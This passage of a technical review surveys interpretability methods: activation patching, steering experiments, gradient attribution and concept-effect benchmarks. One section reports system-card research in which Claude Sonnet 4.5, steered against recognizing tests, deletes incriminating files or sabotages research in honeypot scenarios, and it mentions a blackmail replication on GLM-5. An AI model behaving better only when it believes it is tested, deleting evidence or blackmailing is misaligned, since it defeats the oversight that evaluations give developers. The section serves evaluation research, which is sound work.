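| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 T | 0.54 T | 0.97 | 0.44 T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 8.5 | 0.09 T |
| Readout | 2.98 T | 1 T | 2.98 | 2.98 T |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 T | about 0 | – | 0.01 T |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 T | about 0 | – | 0.43 T |

Without the check, "cherished" at layer 10 looks like a more important site than "sweet" at layer 8, but "sweet" has the larger whole-state effect.

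A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept, because a direction for something else that differs between the inputs could have the same effect. The reference can also be too low, for example because it misses information that the network uses only when three or more regions change together. The measurements inside the network come mainly from models with at most about a billion parameters, and none of the models were instruction-tuned.

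### Illusion or latent structure

Researchers were already arguing about what it means when a learned direction changes the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a direction can combine two unrelated parts: a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs.

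Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Copying along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5, but it does so by making h₂ nonzero, which no input does. The state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

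They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small when it had to choose between two names. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, so the copied information pointed the model toward the wrong name. The table shows how far each patch reduced the log odds of the right name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference between the names on average.

| Where they patched | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
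|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an illusion, because most of its effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself. They accepted the residual stream direction as faithful, partly because it closely matched the direction that the attention heads copying the right name were sensitive to. They thought it unlikely that the MLP really contains two signals that cancel out. They found similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

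Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, h₃ obviously carries the signal. But part of the h₃ direction lies in the space that can't affect the output, because equal and opposite contributions from h₂ and h₃ cancel. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so h₃ would also count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues saw nothing wrong with a direction having a disconnected part, since inputs naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore.

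Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find any structure. A 50% fall in log odds can be trivial if the model was already nearly undecided. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a steady 50% shift matters even without a switch, because three such components together would change the answer. If further experiments confirmed such effects, Wu and colleagues would regard them as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

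The 2026 work doesn't decide between these readings, and having a larger effect than the whole state is not a test for an illusion. In the toy network, the diagonal direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the ratio check. In GPT-2, both learned directions have larger effects than the whole state, including the one that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful. The comparison does measure how much of an effect the network produces through a site when the input changes normally. It produces none through the MLP direction's site, since copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer.

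Wu and colleagues could still be right that the extra effect reveals a pathway the network has learned and uses on other inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether any input can activate such pathways, or whether only an edit can. Finding ordinary sentences that activate them would support Wu and colleagues' reading.

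## Adding a concept direction and measuring behavior

Steering lets researchers choose the size of the change to the activations and plot behavior against it, whereas in activation patching the source input determines the size.

### Steering as a dose-response experiment

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a direction v for the concept, scaled to length 1, and the layer and token positions at which to add it.
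2. Choose several strengths α, both positive and negative.
3. At each strength, add αv to the activations while the model answers a fixed set of prompts.
4. Score the answers in the task's own unit, such as francs wagered or the share of answers that include a harmful action.
5. Plot the average change from the unsteered answers against α.

Researchers need both signs because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. If Δ(α) is the average change at strength α, it splits into two parts:

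directional part: (Δ(α) − Δ(−α)) / 2

shared part: (Δ(α) + Δ(−α)) / 2

Suppose steering at +10 raises the average wager by 30 francs and steering at −10 lowers it by 20. The directional part is 25 francs and the shared part is 5. If both strengths instead raise the wager by 25 francs, the directional part is zero. Adding the concept and subtracting it then have the same effect, which is more likely to come from disruption than from the concept.

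Steering strength is also not a simple quantity, because steering changes both an activation's angle to the concept direction and its length, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Suppose researchers steer the activation (10, 0) along the second coordinate. A strength of 10 turns the activation by 45° and makes it 41% longer. A strength of 20 turns it by 63° and makes it 124% longer. Doubling the strength adds only 18° of rotation but triples the extra length, and whatever later layers add is smaller relative to a longer activation.

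Strong steering can also reduce a model's general performance. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) reports that steering often does so severely, and that many studies either don't measure the loss or underestimate it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks on the steered model and checking how well the model still predicts good text.

### Wagers after open and settled outcomes

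Walsh and Barkett's study of wagers starts from the realization effect, a finding in behavioral economics that people tend to take more risk while a loss is still open, since the next bet might win the money back, and less once the loss is settled. They computed the direction in Gemma 3 4B by taking the average layer-18 activation on settled outcomes and subtracting the average on open ones.

The concept was easy to read from the direction. The settled version of a prompt lay further along it than the open version in 91% of validation pairs and in 93% of 28 new pairs written by a different language model. On prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice, this was true of 81% of pairs, and the average gap between the two versions was a third as large.

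The evidence that this signal affects betting gets weaker with each stricter test. The raw correlation of 84 francs per standard deviation fell to 5 once Walsh and Barkett controlled for differences between the prompts. If prompts about large sums lay further along the direction and also drew larger wagers, the correlation would appear even in a model that ignored whether the outcome was settled. The drop is slightly weaker evidence against the concept than it looks, though, because one of the controls was whether the prompt described a settled or an open outcome, and controlling for that could have removed some of the concept's real influence.

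Matched pairs avoid many of the differences between prompts, because both versions describe the same kind of scenario. If the signal drove the wager, pairs with a larger gap along the direction should also have a larger gap in wagers. The correlation was only 0.07, and it was 0.001 for the risk preference from 1 to 5 that the model also had to give.

Steering intervenes on the model instead of measuring correlations like these. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the last token of the prompt and the last token of each later step of the answer. The table gives the mean changes from the unsteered answers. Positive strengths steer toward "settled".

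| Strength | Answers compared | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | 476 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

At a strength of 50, the only strength the researchers tested in both directions, the part of the change in wagers that depends on the steering direction is −2.3 francs, and the part common to both directions is +9.5. Nearly all of the increase therefore occurred regardless of which way the researchers steered. The median change was zero, so a few large jumps could account for the means. For example, four wagers that went from 100 to 1,000 francs would raise the average of 476 answers by 7.6 francs.

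Unlike the wagers, the risk preference falls steadily from the most negative strength to the most positive, as it would if the direction had a small real effect. This could be noise, because the scores vary by less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, the medians are again zero, and Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals. Still, the case against any effect is weaker for risk preference than for wagers.

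### Malformed answers

Steering can make answers invalid. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers, but at a steering strength of −50, 222 of the 648 answers contained more or fewer. The failure rate varied with the language model that wrote the prompt, from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 49% for a Claude Sonnet model.

Malformed answers can distort the result when a program misreads them. If a steered model numbers its answers and writes "1. 200, 2. 3", a program that takes the first two whole numbers will record a wager of 1 franc. When Walsh and Barkett kept only the answers with exactly two numbers, the mean increase at −50 fell from 11.8 to 7.2 francs.

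The second problem is selection. Suppose half of 100 prompts draw wagers of 100 francs and the other half draw 300, for an average of 200. If steering garbles 40 of the 100-franc answers and changes nothing else, the average of the remaining answers is 267 francs. Comparing each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt, as Walsh and Barkett did, prevents this error. But it can't measure the effect on prompts whose answers were garbled, and steering may influence those prompts most.

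When the outcome is a rate, researchers can at least calculate the lowest and highest values it could have. If 25 of 100 answers are garbled and 6 of the 75 readable ones are harmful, the rate among readable answers is 8%. The rate among all 100 could be from 6% to 31%, depending on how many of the garbled answers would otherwise have been harmful.

### Race, gender and interview rates

Changing a concept can greatly affect a decision that people care about. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job applicants. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding realistic details,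 such as a description of Meta's company culture, led them to favor Black and female applicants.

Karvonen and Marks then neutralized race and gender inside four open-weight models. They did not add the same vector to every activation. Instead, they moved each activation to a neutral point along the direction:

h̃ = h + (b − h·u)u

Here u is the direction for race or gender, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If the averages are 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3, so an activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2 moves up by 1. This method, called affine concept editing, has no strength to tune because the midpoint determines how far each activation moves. The researchers applied it at every layer and token position. In early tests, the simpler method of setting the position along the direction to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable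 to give valid answers.

The table shows the results with Meta's description, averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for White applicants, in percentage points. The last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Overall interview rate | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
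| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |

The intervention nearly eliminated the gaps, but in two of the models it also changed how many people got interviews. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the removal of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to 33%, about the rate for White applicants before and after. But it doesn't fit Gemma 3 12B, where both groups ended up at 67%, above the favored group's earlier 59%, so the edit must have changed something besides the unequal treatment. An employer would notice the change in interview rates, but a report of only the gap would not show it.

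Karvonen and Marks don't report a random-direction control, so it is unclear how much of the gap any edit of this size would remove. Measuring the gap between two versions of a résumé partly guards against this problem, because a general push toward "yes" or "no" affects both versions. The directions came from short synthetic scenarios with no résumés, yet they also reduced gaps when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. For Gemma 3 12B, that gap went from 7.6 points in favor of applicants linked to historically Black colleges to 2.1 points against them.

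### Misbehavior when a test seems less like a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model misbehaved more often when steered against recognizing tests. The main experiment used 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it took no misaligned action in any of the 100.

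The researchers then steered away from 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token position. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the scenario as fictional and one describing it as real. Steering away from any of the 14 reduced how often the model mentioned a test. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8% or 9% with the most effective vectors, but with most vectors it stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

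Ten randomly chosen SAE features, added at the same strength as the other features, led to no misaligned actions. This is good evidence against any strong disturbance being enough to cause misbehavior. The control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied and did not match those of the random features. The rates are also imprecise, since eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and the highest of 14 results will tend to be a little too high.

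Steering raised the rate of misbehavior from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explains only part of the model's good behavior.

The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the study of wagers. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error, looking for large effects without obvious damage, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts. Some damage may have gone unnoticed. In one scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic says steering may have impaired its reasoning. The researchers also could not test the effect in both directions, because the rate started at zero and steering toward test recognition could not have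 lowered it.

Random features are also a weaker control than placebo directions, which have a clear meaning unrelated to the concept. The UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. According to gentic.news, vectors for unrelated concepts changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors for test recognition did. If so, the change in that scenario is weak evidence for an effect specific to test recognition.

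A cleaner check is to build a model whose behavior outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in normal use. Adding a steering vector made it act during evaluation as it would in normal use. No such reference exists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nobody can tell whether 8% is close to how often it would misbehave if it treated the scenarios as real.

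Developers more often report how frequently they can detect a concept than how much it changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for this. In 43% of the card's audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs that the model recognized a test and that this shaped something it did. The card gives little or no estimate of how different the model's behavior would have been without that recognition, or even in which direction, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the measured rates of misbehavior.

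### One direction, four strengths, four behaviors

The simplest summary of a dose-response curve is its slope, for example 2 extra francs per unit of steering. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a number always exists. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. In one common version, moving further along a direction means more of the concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

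Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered a language model toward a different task and not toward the other three. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

A few neurons that read the same direction are enough to make this possible. Let r(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, as in a common type of neuron, and suppose a behavior depends on

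r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3)

The effect is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 upward. Other neurons could produce a second behavior between 4 and 6. A researcher who tested strengths of 1, 3 and 4 would find no effect, and the slope between 1 and 2 would not help predict what happens at 5.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors were trained to behave this way, while most concept directions are differences of averages or SAE features. Training can find directions that the network does not normally use, as the experiments with DAS showed. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better. Anyone who considers some vectors more natural should define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that models may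 use some directions linearly.

The experiments prove that strange curves are possible in ordinary language models, but not that they are common for directions found in the usual ways. To check their own direction, researchers can test it at many strengths and publish the whole curve. If the curve is nearly straight over some range, its slope is meaningful there.

### What a null result means

Steering may have no effect because the model doesn't use the concept for the task. But the researchers may also have chosen the wrong direction, layer, position or strength, or later layers may have compensated for the change.

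In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of direction matters. They steered four open-weight chat models in two games of chance. In one, the player turns over cards for a growing reward and can lose by turning over one too many. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They also gave the models questionnaires about risk-taking. They steered by one standard deviation of the natural variation along each direction, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and measured the difference between the two results, which cancels any effect they share. They counted an effect if it was more than 3.5 times as large as the typical variation among the effects of random directions.

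Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases and the play in none of 40. Stronger steering did not change the play either. Directions built from the models' own choices, by comparing situations in which they took more or less risk, changed the play in all 16 cases, and the typical effect was 42 times the variation among random directions. Researchers who had tried only the directions built from descriptions could easily have concluded that steering can't change how much risk the models take.

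The second kind of direction may represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than risk-taking, because it kept only 7% of its effect in the other game. Directions built from instructions to take risks in the game changed play in 11 of 16 cases. They kept about a third of their effect after Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues such as references to larger quantities.

The same problem would affect any attempt to overturn the null result on wagers. Adding a direction computed from high and low wagers would probably change the wagers, but that direction would represent the size of a bet rather than whether an earlier loss was settled. To show that the model uses the original concept, researchers would need a direction that also distinguishes settled from open outcomes when the wager stays the same.

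When steering a concept doesn't change a model's behavior, a positive control can help show whether the model doesn't use the concept or the intervention doesn't work. Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as settled or open, and steered it while it answered. The share labeled "settled" rose from 14.0% to 19.8% at a strength of +100 and fell to 12.0% at −100. This control has limitations, since the model was right only 52% of the time without steering, some prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice, and the direction differed slightly from the one in the main experiment. Even so, if steering barely changes the model's answer about the concept itself, it is not surprising that its wagers don't change.

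The steering may also have been too weak. The settled and open versions of the wager prompts naturally differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If that figure and the steering strengths use the same scale, a strength of 50 adds only about a third of the natural difference, and only at one position at a time. Walsh and Barkett argue that even weak positive and negative steering would have moved wagers in opposite directions, but this would be detectable only if the effect were large enough to stand out from the noise. They suggest testing layers 14 to 22 and steering at every position.

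A confidence interval would show which effects a null result excludes. If the 95% interval for the directional part ran from −5 to +5 francs, the experiment would rule out any effect large enough to matter for wagers of up to 1,000 francs, at least for that steering method. An interval from −80 to +80 francs would not rule out such an effect.

Testing more combinations of layer, strength and position makes researchers less likely to miss an effect but more likely to find one by chance. Nine layers, five strengths and two choices of position give 90 combinations, and four or five of these would, on average, reach the usual 5% significance level even if steering did nothing. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the combination on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another.

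## Estimating concept effects from gradients and from edited inputs

Measuring the effects of 10,000 neurons on 1,000 prompts by activation patching takes ten million runs of the model. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, then check a short list by intervening.

### The first-order estimate

Let M be the score that the researchers care about, a an activation, and δ the change that an intervention would make to it. The exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). The first-order estimate is

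effect ≈ ∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient, or how fast the score changes per unit of activation. Multiplying by δ cancels the units of activation, so the result is already in the unit of M. If raising an activation by 1 adds 4 francs to the average wager, and a patch would raise the activation by 2.5, the estimated effect is 10 francs. M has to change smoothly for this to work. Log odds, loss and probability-weighted averages do, but accuracy changes only when an answer flips.

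One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network. Estimating the effects of all 10,000 neurons on a prompt therefore takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. When δ is the difference between the activations on two inputs, the method is called attribution patching.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an earlier method that also uses gradients. Researchers train a linear probe to tell examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped objects, from random examples. TCAV computes ∇M · v for each input, where v is the probe's direction, and reports the share of inputs for which it is positive. This share is not in the units of M, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. TCAV gives 100% whether more stripes would add 0.001 or 5 to the log odds of "zebra" in every picture.

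### Saturation

Patches are often too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) on a word, and the log odds of the right answer are 4w. A patch that lowers s from 5 to −5 reduces the weight from 0.993 to 0.007 and the log odds by 3.95. But at s = 5 the weight is saturated, meaning it barely responds to small changes in s. The gradient of the log odds there is only 0.027, so the estimated fall is 0.27. For a patch from 0 to −5, the estimate is too large instead. The gradient at 0 is 1, which gives an estimated fall of 5, while the true fall is 1.97.

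Integrated gradients, another gradient-based method, averages the gradient over several points between the old and new activations. In the first case, the average at s = 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 is 0.396, which gives an estimated fall of 3.96. With enough points the estimate converges to the exact effect, but each point requires another pass through the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a figure of about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more.

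Both kinds of error occur in real models. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching misses many real effects of queries and keys, the vectors an attention head uses to compute its weights. To correct this, it recomputes these weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates were on average about twice the true effects and weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27).

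Zhang and Wang add a correction for curvature, ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the saturated example, this raises the estimated fall from 0.27 to 1.58, which is still much too small. But the correction is 4.9 times the original estimate, and Zhang and Wang use this ratio to flag unreliable estimates, since even a ratio near 1 means that curvature could change an estimate's size or sign. For large patches, they split δ into several steps and correct each one. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

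Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many components on a prompt err in the same direction. They patch a sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates they haven't checked. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to check only the largest estimates. Checking only the largest estimates would also miss the saturated attention head, because its estimate is small.

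### Splitting a truth probe into features

Gradients can also help identify which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements about topics such as cities and inventors and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

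They decomposed the activations with an SAE of 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used |w · d|, which measures how closely the probe's direction w aligns with the feature's direction d. The second used the average size of the gradient of the model's True/False margin, which is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small, but far above the 0.02 and 2.44 expected by chance. To get enough shared features to test, Tiwari and colleagues took longer lists from both rankings and ablated the features that appeared in both. They compared these with an equal number of "probe-only" features, which ranked high for the probe but not for the gradient, and with random features.

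Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The flip rate for shared features peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

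The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs. The last column is the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
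| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The set in the first row was chosen using the probe but no gradients from the model. The selection considered how active each feature is as well as how closely it aligns with the probe. Ablating this set flipped almost as many answers as ablating the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. The probe had therefore found a direction that affects the model's answers, and the failure came from ranking features by alignment alone.

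The gradient ranking has a similar flaw because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone. Ablating a feature with activation f changes its activation by −f, so the first-order estimate of the effect is −f times the gradient. Under their ranking, a feature with a gradient of 5 that is never active would rank above one with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 20, although ablating the first does nothing and ablating the second shifts the margin by about 10. The 5.4% figure therefore doesn't test attribution patching.

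### Valid answers and the direction of the flips

Tiwari and colleagues checked whether the ablations had simply broken the model, and found that every output was still "True" or "False". The shared features also made up less of the activation than the features most aligned with the probe (5.7% of its length against 13.9%), so their larger effect did not come from removing more of the activation. The random features are a weaker control because most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so ablating 16 random ones may remove almost nothing.

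The model mostly became more inclined to answer "False", which checking for valid answers can't detect. Of the 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rate of change was also higher for "True" answers, at about 12% compared with 4% for "False" answers.

The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, with about 74 answers going from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, so the flips did not make the model honest. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them favors "False" whatever the facts are. The flip rate alone would not have shown whether removing the features had removed the deception or only shifted answers toward "False".

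Researchers also need to check that the SAE captures the signal the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same analysis on a probe for cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, but the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the real ones. The researchers did not interpret the ablations causally because they could provide little evidence about the probe.

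### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* uses the first-order estimate to explain why the same direction can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. It measures a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't". The estimated change in that probability is a product of three factors:

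σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here v is the vector added to the activation, and J converts it into a change in each word's logit. The vector r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability the model assigns it.

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the step changes the logits relative to one another.
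- Responsiveness, σ(r), is largest when the concept's words have a total probability of 50% and close to zero when they are very unlikely or almost certain.
- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is whether the step favors the concept's words over others.

Suppose the concept's words have a total probability of 20%, and a step raises their logits by 0.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Capacity is 0.04, responsiveness is 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the concept's probability rises by about 1.6 percentage points. If the step lowers those logits by 0.1 instead, alignment is −1 and the probability falls by about 1.6 points. Raising every logit by 0.1 changes nothing, because capacity is zero. If the words start at a total probability of 0.1%, the original step adds only about 0.01 points.

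The researchers tested this with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added difference-of-means directions and compared cases in which each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Relative to cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering toward a concept could make it less likely. Some of this follows from the algebra, since the first-order effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment adds evidence that the product also describes steering with realistic step sizes.

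The effect of an intervention can depend on its position. In one example, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the researchers add a direction for green. At the last word, capacity is more than three times as high as at earlier positions, but alignment is only 0.14. At the word "green", alignment is 0.88, and the estimated effect on the probability of answering "green" is 3.2 times as large.

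The paper also trained probes restricted to directions with high capacity. Their median accuracy was 90.4%, against 93.8% for ordinary probes, but they were better for steering, with median gains of 17% to 118% depending on the model. These gains often only brought the probes level with the simpler difference of means. The measure is limited to concepts that appear as words in the output, so it would not detect a concept that changes a star rating without being mentioned.

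### Editing the concept in the input

Estimates made inside a network need something outside it to check them against. One such reference is the causal concept effect, which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define as

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

where f is the model's output, and "do" means that someone sets the concept C while leaving everything else as it was. Comparing inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't is not enough, because they usually differ in other ways too.

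Goyal and colleagues illustrated the difference with pictures of a single bar. They trained a network to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Recoloring a bar did not change the network's answer, so the causal effect of color was zero, but color's TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible. When they raised both percentages to 99%, the network did start to use color, and the causal effect rose to 0.58 out of a maximum of 1, while the TCAV score remained 1.0.

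Changing the quality of the food in a restaurant review is harder than recoloring a bar, because someone has to rewrite the text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit 2,299 real reviews, asking them to change one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labeled the aspects in each text and gave it a star rating. Klein measured the nuisance sensitivity of probes on these same reviews, but here the outcome is the model's prediction instead of a probe's score.

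The table shows what happened when an aspect changed from negative to positive. The model is a version of BERT trained to predict the number of stars.

| Aspect | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) | Change in people's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The aspects rank in the same order for BERT as for people, but service and ambiance affect BERT's predictions more than they affect people's ratings. A change from bad to good service raises BERT's prediction by about 0.4 stars more.

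The edits are an imperfect reference. In 176 cases, two edited versions had the same original and the same goal. Their final ratings mostly differed by no more than one star, but even that is large compared with an effect of 0.75. Averaging over many reviews reduces this noise, but the effect for a single review remains uncertain.

### How explanation methods scored

Abraham and colleagues used the edited reviews to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without seeing the edit. For each review, each method predicted how the probabilities of the five ratings would change after the edit. The table gives each method's average error in the direction and in the size of that change.

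| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Average difference between reviews | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Matching, which was meant as a simple baseline, finds another review with the aspects that the edited review should have and estimates the effect as the difference between the model's outputs on that review and on the original. Only INLP was better at estimating the direction of the effect, and only slightly. No method was better at estimating its size. INLP's error in size was larger than that of a random guess, so deleting a concept from the activations often changed the prediction by the wrong amount even when the direction was right.

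TCAV did no better than guessing at the direction of an effect, but it was at a disadvantage in the comparison. Unlike matching and regression, it received no information about whether an aspect was changing from bad to good or from good to bad, so it had to give the same answer for both. The direction it used in activation space also came from separating reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, rather than praise from complaints. Like Tiwari and colleagues' gradient ranking, TCAV leaves out the actual change in the activations.

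A later benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), found much room for improvement. It uses explicit causal models for screening job applicants, detecting diseases and predicting workplace violence. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text. To make an edited version, the researchers changed one concept, updated every concept that depends on it and had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same background details.

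The best method was again a form of matching, which compared texts using a model trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time. The researchers tested LEACE only on disease detection, where its error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method.

Edits written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy they did worse, with an error of 0.55. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews, which helps on CEBaB, where human edits are the reference. LIBERTy's reference also includes the effects of a change on other parts of the text. In its causal model for job applications, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. Swapping only the name and pronouns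 therefore measures a different effect. However, LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, and its causal models are plausible assumptions rather than established facts about hiring or disease.

### Effects of the text and effects of a representation

Editing a review changes every activation that depends on the edited words. The measured effect is therefore that of the concept in the text, and any number of internal representations may contribute to it. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, instead change one internal concept vector, keep the others fixed and measure the output. They state that the result is not an effect of the input.

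The two can differ even when researchers measure both without error. Suppose a model stores food quality twice, as a and b, which are both 1 for good food and 0 for bad food. It predicts

stars = 2 + 1.9 × max(a, b)

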